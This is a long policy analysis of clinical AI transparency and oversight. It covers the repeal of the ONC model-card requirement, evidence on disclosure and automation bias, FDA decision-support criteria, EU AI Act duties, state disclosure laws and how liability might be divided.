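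Clinicians probably make little use of these disclosures at the bedside. A clinician with an alert on the screen has little time for a document with 31 headings. Low use was also partly a result of how ONC wrote HTI-1, which required software to show the attributes only to a limited set of users chosen by the hospital.

Opponents of removing the model cards mostly accept this point but say it overlooks the cards' main readers. AMIA told ONC that transparency generally serves a hospital's AI governance process, and that health systems ask current and prospective suppliers for model cards when considering a tool. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed removing the cards, and that some likewise argued that governance, purchasing and safety teams use them.

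If hospital committees review model cards before a tool is installed, logs from the record software would miss much of that use. A committee may read the card as an email attachment months earlier, and nobody would ever open the screen that displays it. A lack of clicks is therefore weak evidence that hospitals ignore the cards. But this possibility doesn't show that committees read the cards carefully or would have rejected any tool because of one.

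The direct evidence of demand for transparency comes mainly from surveys. AMIA cites an American Medical Association survey in which 78% of physicians said information about how an AI tool's performance is monitored would be useful, and 72% said the same of performance and validation data. The California Department of Justice cites a March 2025 poll by the industry group CHAI, in which about 90% of more than 150 responses rated AI transparency as important. CHAI polled its own members, and people who join a coalition for responsible AI are likely to favor transparency.

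These surveys measure what people say they value, which is poor evidence of what they read. AMIA comes close to conceding this when it says that physicians "may not always access the information" but would be more likely to distrust advice if they could not. Such trust doesn't help patients unless the tool deserves it, and a physician who assumes that someone else has checked the information may look at the output less carefully.

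The best evidence from California comes from an inquiry its attorney general began in August 2022 into how health care providers were using commercial algorithms. Many hospitals said they relied on the supplier's assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how suppliers had built their models, and some had removed race from the data without reporting any test of whether this reduced bias.

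These findings don't contradict ONC's claim that nobody used the attributes, although the California letter presents them that way. Wanting information is different from using it, and the inquiry began more than two years before developers had to supply the attributes. The inquiry does show a need for such information, because hospitals were buying tools they could not assess and nobody had an easy way to check the suppliers' assurances.

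### Understanding what the figures mean

Readers who find the right figures can still draw the wrong conclusion from them. In *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math* (2014), Manrai, Bhatia, Strymish and colleagues asked 61 doctors and medical students at a Boston-area hospital about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test with a false-positive rate of 5%. The question was how likely someone with a positive result is to have the disease. The answer is about 2%, because testing 1,000 people gives about 50 false positives for every true case. Fourteen of the 61 got it right, and the most common answer was 95%.

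A clinician who reads "specificity 95%" on a model card still has to work out how likely an alert is to be correct, which also depends on the model's sensitivity and how common the condition is. A clinician who makes the usual mistake of assuming that 95% of alerts are correct will trust them far too much when the condition is rare, and may trust them more than a colleague who never saw the card.

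Presenting figures as counts can help physicians interpret them. In *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences* (1998), Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave 48 physicians diagnostic problems. The physicians solved 10% of those that used percentages and 46% of those that used counts of people. This suggests that, for a hospital where 2% of patients have sepsis, a card should include the statement "of every 114 alerts, about 16 are correct." HTI-1 let developers choose their own measures, and many that they prefer are hard to convert into such counts.

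Bias can be even harder to recognise from a description. The California letter discusses an algorithm, studied by Obermeyer and colleagues in 2019, that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm used predicted health care costs as a measure of need. Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care, so it underestimated how ill they were.

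Accurate source attributes would have stated that the model predicted cost. Some readers would have seen the danger, but others would have been reassured that the model did not use race as an input. The researchers established the bias by comparing the scores with patients' actual health, which no reader could do from a document alone. Disclosure would have helped here mainly by giving readers a reason to run that test.

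### Experiments with labels

Among the trials of review described earlier, the experiment with two nudges came closest to testing a model label. One nudge was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which is a small part of what a label would contain. The other was the traffic light, and the trial could not separate the effects of the two.

Medicine labels are a useful comparison because they inspired Duke's "Model Facts" label. In *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms* (2009), Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch randomly assigned American adults to receive either the usual small print from drug advertisements or a one-page table of each drug's benefits and side effects. Of those given the table, 68% chose the more effective of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those given the small print.

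This is good evidence that a short label can improve a choice, and the effect was large. However, the experimental conditions favored the label. Everyone received it, had a reason to read it at that moment, and could work out the right answer from the figures. A hospital choosing between two sepsis tools may have to compare results based on different patients and different definitions of sepsis, and its record software may work with only one of the tools.

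A label can also increase the use of a model without making that use safer. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) added detailed model cards to 42 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and found a moderate association with more weekly downloads. People had acted on the cards, but whether that is good depends on whether they chose better models or merely felt more comfortable with well-documented ones.

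Better experiments would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could describe a tool to purchasing committees, with or without a card that reveals poor results at outside hospitals, and compare how many would buy it. They could also test clinicians deciding on alerts, with and without the card, and measure both the detection rate and how often clinicians wrongly override the tool. The second measure matters because a card full of warnings could just make clinicians suspicious of every output.

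### How many hospitals test their tools

ONC named local testing as one of the benefits it had hoped for, and national surveys provide a baseline. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), Nong, Adler-Milstein, Apathy and colleagues analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey and found that about 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested for bias.

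Hospitals were more likely to have tested their models if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger health systems, or had developed models themselves. Among hospitals that used models, 79% had models from the company that made their record software, and HTI-1 later covered this group of tools.

A hospital that has done no testing of its own has only the developer's figures to rely on, so it has the most to gain from good disclosure. It is also likely to be short of money and of people who can interpret a validation study. Disclosure may therefore help these hospitals the least, unless it takes little expertise to understand.

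*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), an ONC data brief, reports higher figures for 2024, when 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias. Differences in how the two analyses counted evaluations may explain some of the increase. The brief also reports that 86% of hospitals in larger systems used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones.

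Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and a hospital could say it evaluates its tools after one quick check. The figures also describe the period before HTI-1's deadline at the end of 2024, so they cannot show whether the attributes led to more testing. If testing was already increasing, a further rise in 2025 would be weak evidence that the rule caused the increase. Researchers would need to compare hospitals that used the attributes with similar hospitals that did not.

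Evidence from other kinds of disclosure suggests that hospitals do respond. Fung, Lim and colleagues (2008) reviewed 45 articles on publishing data about the quality of care and concluded that publication prompts hospitals to work on quality, but that its effect on safety and on how well treatment works was uncertain. Hospitals may respond partly because they dislike looking worse than their competitors. HTI-1 could not put the same pressure on developers, because the attributes were visible to customers but not to the public.

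### What one year without evidence can show

AMIA mainly objects that ONC judged the rule too early. Developers had until 31 December 2024 to comply, and ONC released its proposal to remove the requirement in December 2025. AMIA accepts that there is too little evidence to say how well the model cards work, and argues that this is a reason to keep them until someone finds out. It also asked ONC what kind of literature review supported the claim that no evidence existed.

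The more likely a successful rule was to produce published evidence by then, the more the lack of it counts against the rule. If someone initially gave the rule a 50% chance of working, and a working rule had only a 5% chance of producing a published study within the year, the lack of one should lower the estimate to 49%. If a working rule had an 80% chance of producing a study, the estimate should fall to 17%.

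ONC treated the lack of evidence that disclosure had changed hospitals' decisions as evidence that the rule had failed, though too little time had passed for it to show much. Researchers would have had to collect data on those decisions before and after the deadline, analyse them and get a paper through peer review. For comparison, the first large multi-site validation of Epic's second sepsis model appeared more than three years after the model's release. By the time of the final rule in October 2026, the lack of evidence meant slightly more, but still not much.

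The opponents' position also has a weakness. Neither AMIA nor the California Department of Justice cited a trial in which disclosure improved patients' health, or a hospital that rejected a bad tool because of its source attributes. Examples of such rejections would not take years to collect, because a hospital could describe one in a paragraph of its comments. Some hospitals may have done so, but the two letters rely on surveys, examples of biased algorithms and the general value of transparency.

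A trial that measures patient outcomes would be a poor first test. The Kenyan researchers estimated that they would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest effects of an AI tool on rare events such as death. A card affects patients only by influencing someone's decision about a tool, so its effect would probably be smaller and harder to detect.

Measuring what hospitals do is much more practical. Researchers could randomly choose which hospitals get help finding and interpreting the attributes, then ask both groups what they had tested. If 61% of hospitals test a tool's accuracy locally, the study would need about 350 hospitals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 71%. The hospital survey already reaches more than enough hospitals. ONC could have run such a study before the repeal, and its critics could have asked for one.

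With so little evidence, regulators have to decide whether developers should pay for disclosure before its benefit is proven. ONC thinks they should not. The government expects HTI-5 to save $108.1 million a year from 2027, or about $1.55 billion in present value at a 7% discount rate. That estimate covers the entire rule, so it is little help in judging whether model cards were worth their cost.

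AMIA replies that developers have already done the expensive part, and that the remaining cost is for maintaining the tools, which they ought to do anyway. This is persuasive for established companies but less so for new ones, which would have to build the documentation from nothing. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the final rule, argues that lower barriers to entry will bring more competition and give providers more choice. More choice would help hospitals only if they could tell the products apart, and the attributes were meant to help them do that.

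ONC's complaint about unequal treatment is partly fair, since a developer outside the certification programme could sell a similar tool without disclosing anything. But nearly all general hospitals use certified software, according to the California letter, so the rule covered most of the market. The government could also have removed the inequality by extending the requirement to developers outside the programme.

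The opponents were right that a year was too short to judge the rule, and ONC was right that nobody had demonstrated a benefit. The rule may have done nothing, or it may have improved many purchasing decisions unnoticed; the evidence is consistent with both. It supports rewriting the attributes for purchasing teams more than it supports keeping them unchanged or abolishing them.

### Putting the attributes into contracts

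From 28 December, a hospital that wants this information will have to ask for it. Nonalgorithmic recommends making disclosure of the attributes a condition of purchase and requiring the developer to provide them again with every update. A contract could also go further than HTI-1 did by requiring results for patients like the hospital's own and ruling out "not available" as an answer.

This approach works best for large buyers. A developer may agree to special terms for a chain of 50 hospitals but refuse them to a rural hospital with 25 beds. ONC accepted a version of this argument in the same rule. Gayed reports that ONC dropped its plan to remove 13 privacy and security criteria after providers objected, and that small and rural providers worried most because they had the least power to negotiate such features into a contract.

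Gayed defends treating model cards differently from security features. He argues that the government should guarantee security features because buyers cannot easily verify them, but can let the market decide how a company explains its AI. This distinction is hard to maintain because a small hospital can't verify a developer's training data or bias tests either. The California inquiry found that hospitals were already relying on suppliers' word for such things.

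Providers could also have to pay for documentation. AMIA warned that once a function is no longer part of certification, developers could sell it as an optional extra that small providers cannot afford. The warning was about the proposal's cuts in general, but developers could easily charge for documentation.

Voluntary model cards may fill part of the gap. The California letter states that 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente and UMass Memorial, were using CHAI's model card in 2025. These are large organisations. CHAI also designed its card to satisfy HTI-1, so some developers may lose interest in completing it once the law no longer requires the information.

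Small hospitals would benefit most if the cards were public. Once a large customer has persuaded a developer to write a card, sharing it with everyone else takes almost no extra work. AMIA suggested central or public repositories to make review and comparison more efficient, and CHAI already runs a registry. A large health system could help by requiring in its contract that the developer publish the card.

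### Local testing at a small hospital

A hospital can obtain the developer's figures through a contract, but they may not hold at that hospital. The work needed to check them depends on which figure the hospital wants. For example, a hospital with 3,000 admissions a year, 60 of them with sepsis, would get about 342 alerts a year from the tool in the earlier example, which has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Assume that a clinician needs 15 minutes to decide from a patient's record whether sepsis was present.

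| Check | Staff time | What the hospital learns |
|---|---|---|
| Read the records behind 100 alerts | 25 hours | 14% of alerts are correct, give or take 7 points |
| Read the records of all 3,000 patients | 750 hours | The tool finds 80% of sepsis cases, give or take 10 points |
| Read 300 records and pool the results with nine similar hospitals | 75 hours at each hospital | The same as the previous row, but for the group as a whole |
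| Count the alerts each month | An hour or less | Whether the number of alerts is changing |

Almost any hospital can do the first check, which gives the positive predictive value. Finding out how many cases the tool misses takes 30 times as much work, because the missed cases are among thousands of patients who never triggered an alert. The hospital could save most of that time by using diagnosis codes to identify sepsis, but the results would be less reliable.

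Testing for bias is even harder for a small hospital. If a tenth of its patients belong to a minority group, only about six patients in that group will have sepsis in a year. The tool could miss one or three of them by chance alone, so even a diligent hospital would learn almost nothing about whether it works equally well for that group. In practice, the hospital can only get this information from the developer or other hospitals.

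Shared testing would help with both problems, since ten hospitals together would have 60 such patients with sepsis each year. But this works only if the tool performs similarly at all ten. The second version of Epic's sepsis model performed differently even across four large health systems, because each had trained it on its own patients. Hospitals that pool their data would also have to use the same definition of sepsis, agree on privacy terms and find someone to do the analysis.

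The health care sector asked the Department of Health and Human Services for support with AI governance and help evaluating tools, according to *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026). Officials described those requests in June 2026, four months before the department finalised HTI-5. A public testing service would meet the request for help evaluating tools more directly than a model card, because a small hospital would get a result without running the study itself.

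### Watching a tool after installation

A hospital also has to notice when a tool's performance declines. Nonalgorithmic warns that after the repeal, no federal rule will require developers to monitor a predictive tool once it is in use. That is too broad, because manufacturers of tools that the FDA regulates as devices must still report certain problems. For other tools, monitoring will depend on the hospital and its contract.

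Counting alerts takes little effort and catches some failures quickly. In the hospital described above, a fall in specificity from 90% to 85% would raise alerts from about 29 to about 41 a month. Staff would probably complain about the extra alerts before anyone analysed the data.

A fall in sensitivity is much harder to notice. The hospital has about five patients with sepsis a month, and the tool normally misses one of them. If sensitivity dropped from 80% to 60%, it would miss two, but one extra miss in a single month could easily be chance. The alerts that did appear would look much the same. The more dangerous failure is therefore also the harder one for a small hospital to detect alone, and ending the developers' risk-management duty could matter most there.

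Hospitals can make later checks easier by keeping records of their own reviews. Nonalgorithmic suggests logging which alerts clinicians override, which outputs they reverse and how long each review takes. These records give the hospital a short list of disputed cases to examine, although they do not show whether the clinician or the tool was right. A sudden change in how often clinicians disagree with the tool is a reason to look more closely at both.

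## Legal duties and liability when review fails

If an AI error harms a patient, lawyers may use the hospital's logs of clinician overrides as evidence when they argue about who should have caught it. Lawmakers and regulators have written rules on what reviewers must know and do. Some require documentation so that a clinician can review the output, and others allow review instead of documentation.

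### The US test for avoiding device regulation

In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on the exemption. Software has to meet four criteria, which Faruq and Deoras (2026) list in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an FDA webinar:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
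2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, diagnoses or published guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health care professional, not to a patient.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Software that analyzes scans fails the first criterion, so it is a device no matter how well its output is explained. The fourth criterion, the independent-review test, matters most for software that uses patient records.

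To meet it, the FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software and for which patients, identify its inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The software should also show relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing data. A transparency report could supply much of this information. A developer who documents a tool well enough for clinicians to check it can therefore avoid FDA review.

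The FDA does not think clinicians can independently review a recommendation in an emergency. Software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from blood pressure and smoking history can escape regulation as a medical device, but the same software counts as a device if it predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours. A sepsis alarm is a device for the same reason, although hospitals have used such alarms for years without FDA review. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency still has not defined "time-critical", so developers have to guess which software qualifies.

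The 2026 guidance is more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A list is not necessarily easier to question than a single answer. In Spitzer and colleagues' trial, radiologists followed GPT-4's mistakes more often when it gave them five diagnoses than when it gave them one.

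### Why an opaque model strains the test

One of the FDA's examples is a tool that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, based on the radiologist's report and the rest of the patient's record. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and published a summary of its performance. The tool still fails the independent-review test, because the clinician cannot tell which information it used, whether the developer tested it on separate and representative data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

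Better documentation would fix the first two problems. The third is harder to fix for a complex model, because an after-the-fact explanation may include the wrong variables.

Whether a neural network can pass depends on what "basis" means. Almost none can if it means the actual computation behind a recommendation, but many can if it means evidence that the tool usually works, plus the relevant facts about the patient. The FDA mostly takes the second view, since it asks for adequate background information "regardless of the complexity of the software", but it also wants clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. The second view is more practical, but it weakens the review because clinicians cannot tell from validation results whether the tool is wrong in a particular case.

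Citations can make a language model's answer look easier to review than it is. Ashoo divides the review into three steps: checking that the sources exist and contain the claims, that the model interpreted them correctly, and that its conclusion follows and suits the patient. The first step is quick, but the last can take as long as working out the answer without AI. A clinician who stops after the first may feel more confident than they should.

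The legal test also depends on what the software is *intended* to make possible, not on whether clinicians actually review its recommendations. The FDA says only that developers may need to run usability tests "in some cases". On automation bias, it cites a single 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference, though medical experiments now provide better evidence. In one of these, the Qazi trial, flawed advice misled physicians who had about 12 minutes for each case, which suggests that having enough time does not solve the problem.

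In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on generative AI that counts as a device. The paper considers how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this approach in principle. According to Axios, the FDA is also considering whether to assess these devices somewhat as the medical profession assesses physicians. That would emphasize performance, which suits opaque models better than testing whether someone can follow their reasoning.

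### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on both the developers of "high-risk" systems and the hospitals that use them. These systems include AI medical devices that need approval from an outside certification body.

Article 13 requires developers to supply instructions that describe the system's purpose, accuracy, and known risks and limitations, and explain how to interpret its output. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe the system's performance for particular groups of people.

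Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This requirement is modest, and a developer might try to meet it with an on-screen warning, but many physicians in the Qazi trial made errors even after a 20-hour course.

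Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and, if it suspects a serious risk, suspend use and tell the developer. The hospital must also assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" (quoted in Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026, *The EU AI Act*). Authority and support matter as much as training here. A hospital that gives a trained radiologist 15 seconds for each scan would have trouble arguing that it had supported them.

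The Act's right to an explanation, in Article 86, covers the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage tools, but not AI that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Hospital guides sometimes suggest that patients get more than this. Dennstädt and colleagues, for example, say a hospital's duties include explaining the AI's role to affected people who ask.

### What applies in December 2026

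Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not yet apply to medical devices. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed their application dates, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

| Duty | Start date |
|---|---|
| Ban on practices such as harmful manipulation | February 2025 |
| AI literacy | February 2025; softened in July 2026 |
| Duties of companies that make general-purpose models | August 2025 |
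| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 13, 14 and 26 for stand-alone systems, such as emergency triage | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| Articles 13, 14 and 26 for AI in medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

Until then, European device law requires manufacturers to evaluate their products clinically and supply instructions for use, but it does not contain the AI Act's detailed duties on human oversight.

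Even in 2028, many products will be exempt at first, because a device model already lawfully on sale by then does not have to comply unless its design changes significantly. In 2030, a hospital could therefore still be using an unchanged tool to which none of the three articles applies.

The European Parliament justified the delay by saying that technical standards and support had to be in place first. Hospitals could also benefit from the extra time, since only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready in an EU study that Dennstädt and colleagues cite. Fines for breaching the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

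The duties may be reduced before they take effect. A new paragraph in the AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lets the European Commission limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where device law gives equal or better protection. The Commission could therefore limit developers' duty to make oversight possible (Articles 13 and 14), but hospitals would keep their duty to oversee AI (Article 26).

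The July amendment exempted machinery from the Act's directly applicable rules but gave medical devices no comparable exemption, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced*. The European Commission (2025) had already proposed a separate revision of device law that would also change the AI Act's list of covered product laws. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), Germany's TÜV association warned in September that this would amount to medical devices leaving the AI Act. Its members have a financial interest in the outcome because they certify products, but the concern is reasonable. Article 26 could then stop applying to these devices, along with the Act's other rules.

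### How to test an oversight duty

Neither the FDA's test nor Article 14 sets a minimum detection rate. An inspector could confirm that a hospital had appointed overseers, trained them and kept its logs, even if those overseers caught no errors.

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) proposes that clinicians explicitly confirm each recommendation before it enters the record, that software make disagreement easy, and that hospitals audit patterns of error. The audits are the most useful of these. Confirmation alone proves little, since a doctor can confirm a claim denial in 1.2 seconds, as Cigna's doctors allegedly did.

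A direct test would mix known errors into a reviewer's work. Airport security similarly projects images of fake weapons onto scans of real luggage. A hospital would have to run the test in a copy of its record system, or intercept every planted error before it reached a patient.

Suppose a test has 50 clinicians each review 22 outputs, two of them wrong, for a total of 100 wrong outputs and 1,000 correct ones. If the clinicians correct 60 of the wrong outputs, their detection rate is 60%, give or take about 10 points. The test also has to count wrongful overrides, because with a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, review lowers the error rate only if the detection rate is more than 19 times the wrongful override rate. At the same 60% detection rate, clinicians who wrongly override 20 of the 1,000 correct outputs pass with a ratio of 30, but those who override 50 fail with a ratio of 12.

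Like the experiments with planted errors, this test would probably overstate how well reviewers do in practice, but it would be much better evidence than a training certificate.

*Balancing Innovation and Control* (Bignami, Russo and colleagues, 2025) suggests scaling oversight to the harm a tool could do and enforcing it through device certification. Regulators could then require this kind of experiment before a high-risk tool goes on sale. That would put the cost on developers, who already face an estimated €29,277 a year in compliance costs for each AI product. But a developer can test only whether clinicians can oversee its tool under reasonable conditions, so each hospital would need a smaller test of its own to check whether it provides those conditions.

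### When review replaces the notice to patients

California's AB 3030, in force since 1 January 2025, applies when clinics use generative AI to write to patients about their health. The message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. According to the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a clinic can omit both if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The Medical Board of California (2024) recorded in August 2024 that legislators had added this exemption by amendment. The board can discipline physicians who violate AB 3030.

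Under AB 3030, review substitutes for transparency. This has some logic, because a doctor who checks and sends a draft takes responsibility for it, much as they would for a letter an assistant typed, and patients might soon ignore a notice that appeared on every message.

However, the exemption's safety depends on how well doctors review the drafts. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues, doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. At that rate, if a clinic sent 1,000 AI drafts and 50 contained errors, about 33 faulty messages would reach patients without any notice. The health care lawyer Carolyn Metnick advises clinics not to let review become a rubber stamp, and relays the concern that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security.

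Patients also know things the reviewer may have forgotten, such as a past reaction to a drug. A notice might prompt some of them to question a message, though it is unclear how many. AB 3030 does not specify how carefully the provider must read, so a clinic could claim the exemption for every message it sends.

Other states combine review and disclosure differently. In Texas, SB 1188 requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and to tell their patients they use AI. HB 149 requires providers to disclose AI used in care no later than the day treatment begins, except in emergencies. Illinois restricts AI in psychotherapy, and Utah requires some professionals to disclose generative AI in high-risk conversations, such as those that involve medical advice.

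| State law | In effect from | Human review | Notice to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | January 2025 | Optional | Required unless a provider reviewed the message |
| Utah's AI disclosure law, as amended | May 2025 | Not required | Required in high-risk interactions |
| Illinois therapy law | August 2025 | Required for AI treatment plans | Consent required if AI records or transcribes sessions |
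| Texas SB 1188 | September 2025 | Required | Required |
| Texas HB 149 | January 2026 | Not required | Required |

Texas's SB 1188 is the better model for diagnosis because patients still learn that AI was used if the review fails. California does make review compulsory for refusals of insurance coverage, under SB 1120.

### Whether the doctor should carry the risk

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) gives an example that none of these laws resolves. An endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the doctor accepts the output, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and they may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the AI was right.

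Fear of a lawsuit makes the doctor's incentives differ from the patient's interests. Suppose a missed cancer does 20 times the harm of an unnecessary biopsy. A biopsy is then worthwhile if the chance of cancer is above 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. A doctor who also fears a lawsuit might treat a missed cancer as 60 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, and so recommend a biopsy whenever the chance is above about 1.6%. Patients with a risk between 1.6% and 4.8% would then have biopsies that do more harm than good on average.

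Toro-Tobon and colleagues, writing in *The BMJ* in May, argue that keeping a "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. This approach relies on clinicians who are already short of time to care for patients and also reliably correct opaque AI systems. They note that weak regulation makes this worse, because hospitals often develop their own emergency risk scores without outside oversight, and primary care doctors often use general-purpose chatbots that no device regulator has assessed.

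The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline US doctors, took the opposite position in April 2024. Ashoo quotes its policy that the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should be accountable for any harm. The federation accepts that doctors may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation, but still expects them to justify their decisions.

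This is reasonable for the endocrinologist, who can point to what the ultrasound showed, but much less so when the AI's output is the only evidence, as with a risk score based on hundreds of variables. The federation's members also have no power over developers, so a policy written for them was likely to focus on doctors. The policy describes professional discipline and does not settle who should pay compensation.

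The American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework in August 2026 with the Digital Medicine Society. According to Axios, it describes doctors' responsibilities, including clinical judgement and stewardship of technology, as "remarkably stable" while their tasks change. However, under a policy the AMA adopted in 2019, developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for its failures and carry insurance. This does not settle the harder case, in which a doctor formally makes the decision but mostly relies on the AI.

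In Liu and Wu's experiment, telling doctors that they bore full responsibility had no detectable effect on their accuracy. This weakens the case for strict accountability as a way to improve review.

### How mock jurors judge doctors

Under US malpractice law, a doctor's liability generally depends on whether they acted as a reasonable colleague would have. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen argued that this standard protects doctors who stick to standard care, and so encourages them to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway.

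*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how ordinary people judge doctors who accept or reject an AI's advice. About 2,000 US adults read a scenario in which an AI recommended either standard or unusual treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual treatment, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly protect doctors. Jurors may therefore be more open to AI-guided treatment than Price and colleagues feared, and standard care may be a weaker defence once an AI has advised against it.

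Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) studied missed diagnoses in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. Their 1,334 participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. The results for the brain bleed were:

| What the AI did | What participants learned about its errors | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 56% |
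| Also missed the bleed | Nothing | 50% |
| Also missed the bleed | 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34% |
| Flagged the bleed | Nothing | 73% |
| Flagged the bleed | Half of its alarms are wrong | 49% |

The radiologist looked considerably worse when overriding a correct alarm than when missing the bleed without AI. Agreeing with a mistaken AI did not reliably protect the radiologist, since the difference between 56% and 50% could be due to chance. The cancer scenario showed the same pattern, but information about error rates made less difference.

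These results would encourage radiologists to act on almost every alarm. Radiologists who did so would dismiss fewer correct alarms, but they would also stop filtering out false ones, which is often the reason for having a reviewer. Neither scenario involved a patient harmed by a false alarm, so the experiment cannot show how jurors would judge a doctor who followed one. If such patients rarely sue, the pressure to accept alarms is even stronger.

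Participants in both studies read a short text alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. But doctors respond to lawsuits they fear as well as actual ones, and a record of the AI's alarm makes it easy to find that a doctor overrode it.

The error rates in the table also give doctors a practical reason to want transparency reports. At least in the brain-bleed scenario, a radiologist who dismissed an alarm has a much better defence if they can show that half of the tool's alarms are false. They may be unable to show this if the developer never published the figure.

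### Ways to divide liability

Courts and legislators could place the cost of an AI error on any of the parties involved.

| Who pays | What it encourages | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Careful review, but also unnecessary tests | The clinician cannot improve the tool |
| Hospital | Local testing, enough staff, dropping poor tools | Small hospitals cannot test much |
| Developer | Fewer errors and franker warnings | Patients may struggle to prove a defect in an opaque model |
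| Each party, according to fault | Care by everyone | Long and expensive disputes over who caused the harm |
| A no-fault fund | Quick payment to patients | Little pressure to improve, unless contributions depend on past harm |

One way to assign liability is to ask who can prevent errors with the fewest resources. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs a month at one hospital, 20 of them wrong, and reviewers catch eight. If the hospital gives reviewers two more minutes for each output, about 33 hours a month, and their detection rate rises from 40% to 60%, they catch four more errors. If the developer instead halves the tool's error rate and reviewers still catch 40%, six fewer errors get through, and every other hospital that uses the tool gets the same improvement. On these figures, placing all the liability on the clinician would leave out the developer, who can prevent more errors.

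Developers should not bear all the liability either. They cannot control whether a hospital uses the tool on unsuitable patients, sets a bad alert threshold or leaves reviewers no time. Abulibdeh and colleagues recognise this by proposing to move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy AI, though developers and deployers would still have to settle their shares.

European law is shifting liability towards developers. A 2024 directive on product liability treats software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it. A court can presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult for the patient to prove, so opacity protects developers less. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, so national law still largely decides when a hospital or doctor is at fault. Gitau regards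 the division of responsibility between clinician, developer and institution as unresolved.

American patients face more obstacles. Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, and a manufacturer can often meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. Clearance through the 510(k) pathway, which most AI devices use, does not generally protect the maker from lawsuits. But developers can use contracts to pass the risk to hospitals, and a small hospital has little power to refuse.

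No-fault compensation would reduce the pressure to practise defensive medicine. Swedish patients can already claim for avoidable injuries without proving negligence. This may have made it easier for radiologists in the MASAI trial to overrule the AI's most serious flags, though the trial did not test that.

Liability could also depend on disclosure. A developer who withheld a known false-alarm rate would pay for errors that the rate could have helped a reviewer catch. If the developer had disclosed the rate, the hospital would have to show that it gave the reviewer this information, enough time and the authority to disagree. The clinician would then be liable only for ignoring evidence that a reasonable colleague would have acted on. The parties would still dispute fault, but developers and hospitals would have a financial reason to make review work.
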